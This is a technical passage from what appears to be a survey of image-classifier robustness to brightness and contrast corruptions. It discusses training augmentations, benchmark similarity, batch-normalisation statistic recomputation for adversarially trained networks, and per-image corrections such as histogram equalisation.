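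*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) develops model-based robust training, which uses models of natural variation to generate the altered training images. If such a model learned from photographs taken in dim and bright light, it could in principle reproduce the clipping and colour changes that occur in real lighting but that a simple formula omits. Brightness may be hard to learn, though. When Calian and colleagues adjusted two of their image-to-image networks to imitate the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, both reproduced most of them well but did poorly on brightness and snow.

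### Whether similar training gives away the test

Researchers usually remove the benchmark's own corruptions from their training operations, but an operation with a different name can have much the same effect. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) shows this with motion blur. Networks trained on blends of slightly shifted copies of an image did much better on motion blur than a standard network, although they were not trained on motion blur. Such blends look much like a blurred picture. Training on colour operations did not improve performance on motion blur.

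To measure such similarity, they run images through a network trained in the ordinary way and record how a transform t changes the signals in its last hidden layer, on average:

f(t) = average over images of [ h(t(x)) − h(x) ]

Here h(x) is the layer's output for image x. The distance between a training method and a corruption is then

d = the smallest value of ‖f(a) − f̄‖ over many sampled training alterations a

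where f̄ is the average of f over examples of the corruption. Taking the smallest distance means that a few similar training images are enough to make d small. They chose this definition after training networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, in which random pixels take extreme values. The error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

They then trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets of AugMix's nine operations. The distance predicted the error rate well for twelve of the fifteen CIFAR-10-C corruptions, including contrast, with rank correlations above 0.6. Brightness was an exception. Mintun and colleagues suggest that their measure may represent it badly because brightness is a single statistic that varies greatly from picture to picture. The error on brightened images also varied by only about two points across training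 methods, compared with about fifteen for contrast, so there was little to predict.

The good contrast results of AugMix and AutoAugment are therefore probably due in part to similarity between their training images and the test images. To measure how much of the benefit carries over to less similar images, Mintun and colleagues built new test sets from ten corruptions, such as sparkles and checkerboard patterns, that were unlike the benchmark's by their measure. AugMix lowered the average error from 27.0% to 11.1% on CIFAR-10-C and from 27.1% to 16.0% on the new CIFAR-10 corruptions, so about 70% of the gain remained. AutoAugment also kept most of its gain on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet its gain fell from 3.1 points on the benchmark to 2.0 on the new corruptions.

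When the training transforms resemble the test corruptions, performance on unknown corruptions is harder to predict from the test results. This matters less to someone who expects lighting changes and trains for them. The similarity also makes the TSS result more surprising, because a model trained on brightness changes should have had an advantage on the brightness test.

### Transfer between relatives

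Li and colleagues rated noise and blur as transferring better than brightness and contrast. Their rating can be compared with an experiment by Yin and colleagues, who held out one CIFAR-10-C corruption at a time. For each corruption and severity, they trained a network on the other corruptions at the same severity, leaving out motion blur and snow for technical reasons, and tested it on the held-out one. The accuracies are percentages averaged over severities.

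| Corruption held out | Vanilla | Trained on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 93.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 94.5 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 90.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 90.6 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 94.1 |

Noise and blur gain more than 20 points each. Both have similar corruptions in the training set, such as speckle noise for shot noise and defocus blur for Gaussian blur. Contrast gains 8 points, possibly from training on fog. Fog gains less than one point, even though the network has trained on contrast changes, so transfer seems to work better from fog to contrast than from contrast to fog.

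Accuracy on brightened images falls by 0.8 points, which matches the average loss of clean accuracy in these networks. But the vanilla network was already within 1.3 points of its clean accuracy on brightened images, so better training could hardly have improved the result. The same limit affects Li and colleagues' comparison. Severe brightness lowered their vanilla CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by only about 6 points, while noise and blur lowered it by more than 50. A training method can look poor at generalising to brightness simply because ordinary networks already handle brightness well.

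### Why TSS could train on brightness and still do worse

TSS may have been trained on moderate changes and then tested on extreme ones. The table compares the random changes in TSS training, normally distributed with standard deviations of 0.3 for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for ImageNet, with the benchmark's changes at severity 5. For contrast, the table lists k, the logarithm of the contrast factor in the formula e^k (x + b).

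| | Change at severity 5 | Standard deviations from the centre | Training copies at least this extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, CIFAR-10 | 0.3 added | 1.0 | 16% |
| Brightness, ImageNet | 0.5 added | 1.25 | 11% |
| Contrast, CIFAR-10 | factor 0.15 | 6.3 | practically none |
| Contrast, ImageNet | factor 0.05 | 7.5 | practically none |

During its two epochs on ImageNet, the TSS model would have seen more than a quarter of a million copies with at least as much added brightness as the benchmark uses. Almost no training copies had contrast changes as severe as the benchmark's. In an appendix, Li and colleagues write the contrast factor as 1 + c instead, but if they drew c from the same distributions, such copies would still make up less than 1%. Yet TSS beat the vanilla model on severe contrast and trailed it on severe brightness, which is the opposite of what a limited training range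 would have produced.

Widening the range would also lower TSS's accuracy on clean images. In its ImageNet brightness model, raising the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.5 reduced clean accuracy from 73.2% to 69.4%. Contrast augmentation covered a far wider range of contrasts without this loss, perhaps because networks trained this way classify each test image once, unaltered, while TSS takes a vote over its predictions for altered copies.

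The form of the brightness change is a better candidate. With 0.5 added, the plain addition that TSS uses and the benchmark's clipped HSV shift turn the same pixels into quite different ones:

| Original pixel (red, green, blue) | TSS | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Light grey: 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Lighter grey: 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Dull orange: 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.45, 0.225 |

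In the TSS version, the two greys stay as far apart as before and the orange fades towards grey. In the benchmark's version, the greys both become white and the orange stays just as saturated. A network could cope with every brightness change in TSS training by ignoring the average of each colour channel, but this would not prepare it for lost highlights or stronger colour differences.

A similar mismatch exists for contrast. Because TSS fades pictures towards black, it needs added brightness to imitate a fade towards mid-grey. Matching the two formulas gives

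b = (1 − c) / (2c)

For a contrast factor of 0.75, b is about 0.17, a value that was drawn often in TSS training. For a factor of 0.15, b is about 2.8, which is more than nine standard deviations from zero on CIFAR-10. TSS training therefore included mild versions of the benchmark's contrast change but no severe ones. The large lead of TSS on severe CIFAR-10 contrast suggests that training on mild fading can help with severe fading, but the model also trained on blur, shifts and faint noise, any of which may have contributed.

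The mismatch in form can explain why brightness training helped TSS little on the benchmark, but it does not by itself explain why TSS did worse than the vanilla model, which had not trained on the benchmark's version either. Lower clean accuracy accounts for the whole gap on CIFAR-10, but the extra drop of about 8 points on ImageNet still needs explaining. The formulas show that the transforms differ, and the published settings show that the amounts of brightness overlap, but neither shows how much the mismatch lowers accuracy.

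Li and colleagues released their code and trained models, so someone could measure much of this without new training. They would brighten the same ImageNet photographs by 0.5 in three ways: plain addition, addition with clipping, and the benchmark's own function. They would then compare the vanilla model with two TSS models, one trained only on brightness and the other on all four transforms, each with and without the vote over altered copies.

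If the brightness-only model matched the vanilla model under plain addition but did worse once clipping began, clipping would be the likely cause. A further drop under the benchmark's brightness function would suggest that the function's treatment of colour also contributed. If only the four-transform model did worse, even under plain addition, training on blur or the other transforms would be a better explanation. A gap that appeared only with the vote would suggest that smoothing was the cause. Isolating the effect of range would require new training runs with the benchmark's brightness function, some with additions of up to 0.2 and others of up to 0.5.

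## Shifted statistics inside the network and correction at test time

Updating the stored batch normalisation averages, without changing the weights, restores most of the accuracy that adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers lose on low-contrast photographs. Most convolutional networks apply batch normalisation throughout. The averages record how strong each internal signal usually was during training, and a change in contrast or brightness can make them wrong.

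### Batch normalisation and its stored averages

A feature is a signal that a layer computes at every position in an image, such as the strength of vertical edges. Batch normalisation turns the feature's value z into

ẑ = γ (z − μ)/σ + β

where μ is the feature's mean, σ is its standard deviation, and γ and β are constants that the network learns. During training, the program computes μ and σ for each batch over all its images and positions, and keeps a running average of both. At test time it uses the stored averages, so that the answer for one image does not depend on the others in the batch.

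Suppose a feature that measures the difference between neighbouring pixels has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on ordinary photographs, with γ = 1 and β = −0.5. An edge of strength 0.2 then gives 0.2/0.1 − 0.5 = 1.5. At 15% contrast the same edge has a strength of 0.03 and gives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which the usual activation function replaces with zero. Later layers then receive no signal from the edge, although it is still in the picture. The feature's standard deviation on the faded photographs is 0.015, and if the program uses that value instead of 0.1, the edge gives 1.5 again.

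A uniform brightness shift doesn't affect this feature, but it does affect one that averages the pixels in a patch. If that feature has a stored mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25, adding 0.3 to every pixel raises all its normalised values by 1.2. Replacing the stored mean with the new one, 0.75, removes the offset.

### Recomputing the averages for ordinary networks

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, ran corrupted images through trained networks and recomputed μ and σ from them. This requires no labels and no further training. For small batches, they blended the new mean with the stored one:

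μ̄ = N/(N + n) · μ_stored + n/(N + n) · μ_new

Here n is the number of test images and N sets the weight of the stored value. The variance follows the same rule.

Recomputing the averages separately for each corruption and severity raised an ordinary ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%. Its error fell on all fifteen corruptions, and average error also fell for all 25 ordinary networks tested. With batches of eight images, blending the new averages with the stored ones gave 48.6% accuracy. Without blending, the network needed batches of about eight images to match its original accuracy, and it gained most of the benefit by 32.

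Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, got similar results with 32 images, including a rise from 73.9% to 84.3% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C. One reason so few images suffice is that the means and variances depend mostly on the viewing condition and little on what the pictures show. They found that two batches of different clean photographs had nearly the same means and variances, while clean and noisy batches differed more, even when they showed the same photographs. Mirza (2022), in *The Norm Must Go On*, updated these statistics gradually as images arrived and needed less than 1% of the corrupted CIFAR-10-C test images.

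### Recovery of adversarially trained networks

In *Covariate Shift Adaptation for Adversarially Robust Classifier*, Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021) applied the same correction to two adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks, one with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 and the other with an ℓ2 radius of 3. The table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNet-C. The accuracy for each corruption is averaged over the five severities.

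| | Vanilla: stored | Recomputed | ℓ∞-trained: stored | Recomputed | ℓ2-trained: stored | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.2 | 74.4 | 62.8 | 60.8 | 59.8 | 58.3 |
| Contrast | 38.8 | 50.9 | 9.1 | 43.0 | 9.6 | 44.0 |
| Fog | 44.1 | 58.3 | 6.9 | 45.2 | 6.1 | 42.4 |
| Brightness | 66.5 | 69.8 | 54.4 | 58.4 | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 31.5 | 42.0 | 24.0 | 55.5 | 23.4 | 54.3 |
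| All 15 corruptions | 39.0 | 49.0 | 32.2 | 51.7 | 31.3 | 50.3 |

On contrast, the robust networks gain about 34 points and the vanilla network gains 12. The robust networks still trail the vanilla one by 7 to 8 points when all three use recomputed averages, but they now trail it by about 15 points on clean images. Subtracting the loss in clean accuracy gives the extra drop, in percentage points:

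| | ℓ∞-trained: stored | Recomputed | ℓ2-trained: stored | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 17.3 | −5.7 | 13.8 | −9.2 |
| Fog | 24.8 | −0.5 | 22.6 | −0.2 |
| Brightness | −0.3 | −2.2 | −0.3 | −1.7 |

Recomputing the averages therefore removes the whole extra drop on contrast and fog. The negative contrast figures may make the robust networks look slightly better than they are, since a network that starts with lower accuracy can lose less of it on the faintest images. There was no extra drop on brightness, and all three networks gain only 3 to 4 points.

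The robust networks needed somewhat larger batches. Nandy and colleagues measured this only on strong Gaussian noise, where the ℓ∞-trained network had 0.4% accuracy with stored averages. Without blending, it reached 11.5% with batches of 8 images, 37.1% with 32, 41.4% with 64 and 44.8% with 512. Correcting for contrast changes might take fewer images or more.

### What the recovery implies

Schneider and colleagues argue that if correcting the averages restores accuracy, the features the network relies on must still be present in the corrupted images. The robust networks' recovery on contrast supports this especially well, because they classified about 9% of the faded photographs correctly with stored averages and more than 40% with recomputed ones. So in at least a third of the photographs, the object was still there and the networks' weights could detect it. The fault lay in how the networks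 handled the scale of their signals.

This supports a version of the insensitivity account in which robust training leaves a network insensitive to faint detail at its stored scale but still able to use that detail at a larger one. In the numerical example, dividing by 0.015 instead of 0.1 makes the feature respond almost seven times as steeply to differences between pixels. It also amplifies an attacker's changes to the faded picture by the same factor.

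The recovery is harder to explain if reliance on coarse structure is the main cause of the drop. Recomputing the statistics leaves every filter unchanged, so a network that had learned to ignore fine detail should still largely ignore it, yet the extra drop on fog and contrast disappears. However, the correction does change the balance between features, and nobody seems to have measured which frequencies these networks rely on before and after it.

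It is unclear why wrong averages harm robust networks so much more than vanilla ones. Recomputing the averages also more than doubled the robust networks' accuracy on Gaussian noise, so the problem is not limited to faint images. Averages gathered from adversarial images may be part of the cause. AdvProp, which keeps these separate from the averages for clean images, had no extra drop on fog in tests by Kireev and colleagues, though it still had one on contrast.

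The same test could help explain the TSS network's extra drop of about 8 points, which is still unexplained. The TSS network for ImageNet is a ResNet-50, which normally uses batch normalisation, and its additional training would have updated the stored averages on blurred, shifted and re-lit copies. If recomputing those averages on brightened photographs removed the extra drop, they would be the likely cause.

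### Networks that store no averages

Group normalisation computes the mean and spread of small groups of features separately for each image, both in training and at test time. *Distribution Mismatch Correction for Improved Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compares it with batch normalisation in ordinary networks. On ImageNet-C, accuracy on contrast was 56.9% with group normalisation and 40.4% with batch normalisation. Accuracy on fog was 61.3% with group normalisation and 56.8% with batch normalisation. On CIFAR-10-C, the contrast figures were 88.2% and 73.9%, respectively.

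Filter response normalisation also stores no averages, but it reached only 39.4% on ImageNet-C contrast. It divides each feature by its typical size without first subtracting the mean. If a feature has a large mean, its typical size stays nearly the same on a faded picture, so the division leaves its faint variation faint. This may explain the poor result, although the method gained almost 10 points over batch normalisation on CIFAR-10-C.

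Schneider and colleagues conclude that batch normalisation itself is not why networks fail on corrupted images. Across all corruptions, their networks with group normalisation did somewhat better than batch-normalised networks using stored averages, but clearly worse than those using recomputed averages. They suggest that a network without stored averages is still affected by shifted signals, but that these are harder to correct because its weights have absorbed them.

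Vision transformers provide the strongest evidence that stored averages are not the only cause. They usually use layer normalisation, which rescales the signals for each patch of the image and stores no averages. The robust CLIP encoders that Robust-LLaVA tested are vision transformers, yet they failed almost completely on low-contrast images. One possible reason is that CLIP adds a fixed code for each patch's position before the first normalisation. The code stays the same size when contrast falls, so normalisation cannot restore the image's weakened signal to its usual strength. It is unknown whether adversarial fine-tuning makes this worse.

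### Correcting a single image

A program can also correct the picture itself before classification. Per-image standardisation subtracts each colour channel's mean m and divides by its standard deviation s. After contrast reduction the mean is still m and the standard deviation is cs, so

(x′ − m)/(cs) = c(x − m)/(cs) = (x − m)/s

The factor c cancels, so the network receives the same input as for the original picture. *Visual Representations* (2014) describes the same principle for image patches, where dividing by the average strength of the local brightness gradients makes a patch's description insensitive to any change of the form ax + b.

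Most ImageNet classifiers standardise their input with one fixed mean and spread for the whole dataset, which does not correct a faded picture. The mean and spread must come from the picture itself, and from each channel separately. If a picture has channel means of 0.4 and 0.6, that difference survives the fading, so a single spread for the whole picture would mostly measure its tint and would not restore the faint detail.

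Recomputed batch averages have a similar weakness. Suppose brightness has a standard deviation of 0.2 within each photograph and 0.12 between the averages of different photographs. At 15% contrast, the standard deviation within photographs shrinks to 0.03, but the one between them stays at 0.12. A feature that follows brightness then has a standard deviation of about 0.124 over the batch. Dividing by it restores less than a third of the normal variation within a photograph, whereas standardising each image restores all of it.

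Rounding limits how well stretching the contrast can restore a faded picture. Storing pixel values as whole numbers changes each one by up to half a step. Stretching a picture from 5% to full contrast multiplies this error by 20, to as much as 10 steps out of 255, while stretching from 15% gives an error of at most about 3 steps. Stretching also magnifies JPEG artefacts.

Standardisation would also cancel a uniform brightness shift, but it cannot undo clipping. In the earlier example of three grey pixels brightened at severity 5 of ImageNet-C, the gap between the two lighter pixels would still be less than a tenth of the gap between the two darker ones after standardisation.

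In *GC-ART*, Huang and Huang (2026) measured the difference between the two transforms. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with the stronger brightness and contrast settings of ImageNet-C. Histogram equalisation replaces each pixel's value with its rank in the image, so a pixel lighter than 70% of the others becomes about 0.7. Fading leaves the ranks unchanged apart from ties caused by rounding. CLAHE equalises small regions separately and limits how much contrast is amplified. GC-ART, their own method, uses a small network to choose a tone curve for each image. They used each correction in both training and testing. The table gives accuracies in percent.

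| | Clean | Contrast | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 92.2 | 46.3 | 85.8 |
| Histogram equalisation | 89.8 | 89.1 | 82.0 |
| CLAHE | 90.0 | 58.7 | 75.1 |
| GC-ART | 92.1 | 48.5 | 85.4 |

With histogram equalisation, reducing contrast lowers accuracy by less than 1 point relative to clean images, compared with 46 points without it. Even at 5% contrast, the network is 87.1% accurate. Brightening lowers its accuracy by 7.8 points, slightly more than the 6.5 points the uncorrected network loses, as one would expect if clipping and altered colours cause most of the harm.

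This is nearly a best case for equalisation. Huang and Huang changed the images in memory, which may have avoided the rounding loss, and they note that equalisation suits changes that affect the whole image uniformly. They also tested only ordinary training. Still, the result makes it more plausible that preprocessing explains much of the gap on severe contrast between Ford and colleagues' vanilla model and Li and colleagues' vanilla model.

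Correction methods rank differently on photographs taken in real fog. In *Rethinking Image Histogram Matching for Image Classification*, Otsuka, Shoji and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on daytime photographs and tested it on vehicles photographed in fog. Accuracy was 14.3% without correction, 31.5% with histogram equalisation and 38.5% with CLAHE. CLAHE probably did better because it corrects contrast locally, and fog thickens with distance and so varies across the picture. Their own method replaces each image's sorted pixel values with a fixed set learned along with the classifier. It reached 44.2% in fog but lowered daytime accuracy from 79.8% to 77.6%. The foggy photographs came from a different collection, so fog alone may not explain the low accuracy without correction.

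Correcting the image and recomputing the averages can complement each other. *RxRx1* (2023) reports results for microscope images of cells, where laboratory conditions vary between experiments. Accuracy was 75.1% when each image was standardised by its own statistics, and 68.4% when it was standardised by averages from control images in the same experiment. Recomputing the batch averages as well raised these figures to 87.1% and 83.6%.

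### Contrast gain control

Divisive normalisation, a model of how the visual system adjusts to contrast, applies the correction locally and inside the network. In a simple form it replaces a feature z with

y = z / (k + a)

where a is the average size of nearby features and k is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If fading shrinks both z and a by the factor c, the output hardly changes as long as ca is much larger than k. With z = a = 0.2 and k = 0.01, y is 0.95 at full contrast and still 0.5 at 5% contrast, where z alone has shrunk to a twentieth.

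*Image Segmentation via Divisive Normalization* (2024) tested such layers in networks that label every pixel of a street scene, and found that they helped more as artificial fog thickened. *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations* (2025) put contrast-based preprocessing in front of a ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, which improved overall robustness on the CIFAR-100 version of the corruption benchmark. Both results are encouraging for ordinary networks, but neither paper tested adversarially trained ones.

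### Mixed batches, uneven lighting and attacks

Recomputation assumes that the images in a batch share a condition. In the edge example, one ordinary photograph among 31 faded ones raises the batch's standard deviation from 0.015 to about 0.023 and lowers the edge's output from 1.5 to 0.8. If half the batch is ordinary, the edge disappears again. When Schneider and colleagues mixed all corruptions and severities, recomputation raised accuracy only from 38.9% to 39.1%. A camera in steady fog would meet the assumption, but a service that classifies unrelated photographs from many users would not.

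*Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* (2023) detects the type of corruption and then chooses suitable averages, so it doesn't need a uniform batch. This raised accuracy by around 8% on CIFAR-10-C and 4% on ImageNet-C. Brightness and JPEG compression were the only corruptions on which it made almost no difference.

Recomputing the statistics can be harmful when a change affects only part of the image. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) gives the example of a black border around every image. The border changes the averages, which then distort the signals from the untouched interior. A deep shadow across part of a scene could have a similar effect.

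Recomputing the averages might also weaken the resistance to attack that robust training is meant to provide. When Nandy and colleagues attacked networks that used recomputed averages, accuracy instead rose from 34.2% to 41.1% for the ℓ∞-trained network and from 35.4% to 37.0% for the ℓ2-trained one. But their attacker altered each image to fool the network and did not try to distort the averages. Every image in a batch affects μ and σ for the others, so someone who can submit a few extreme images could change the network's answers for other images in the batch.

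Networks trained on very large datasets may not benefit from the correction. Schneider and colleagues tested networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Recomputing the averages did not change a smaller network's error on ImageNet-C, and it slightly increased the error of the largest.
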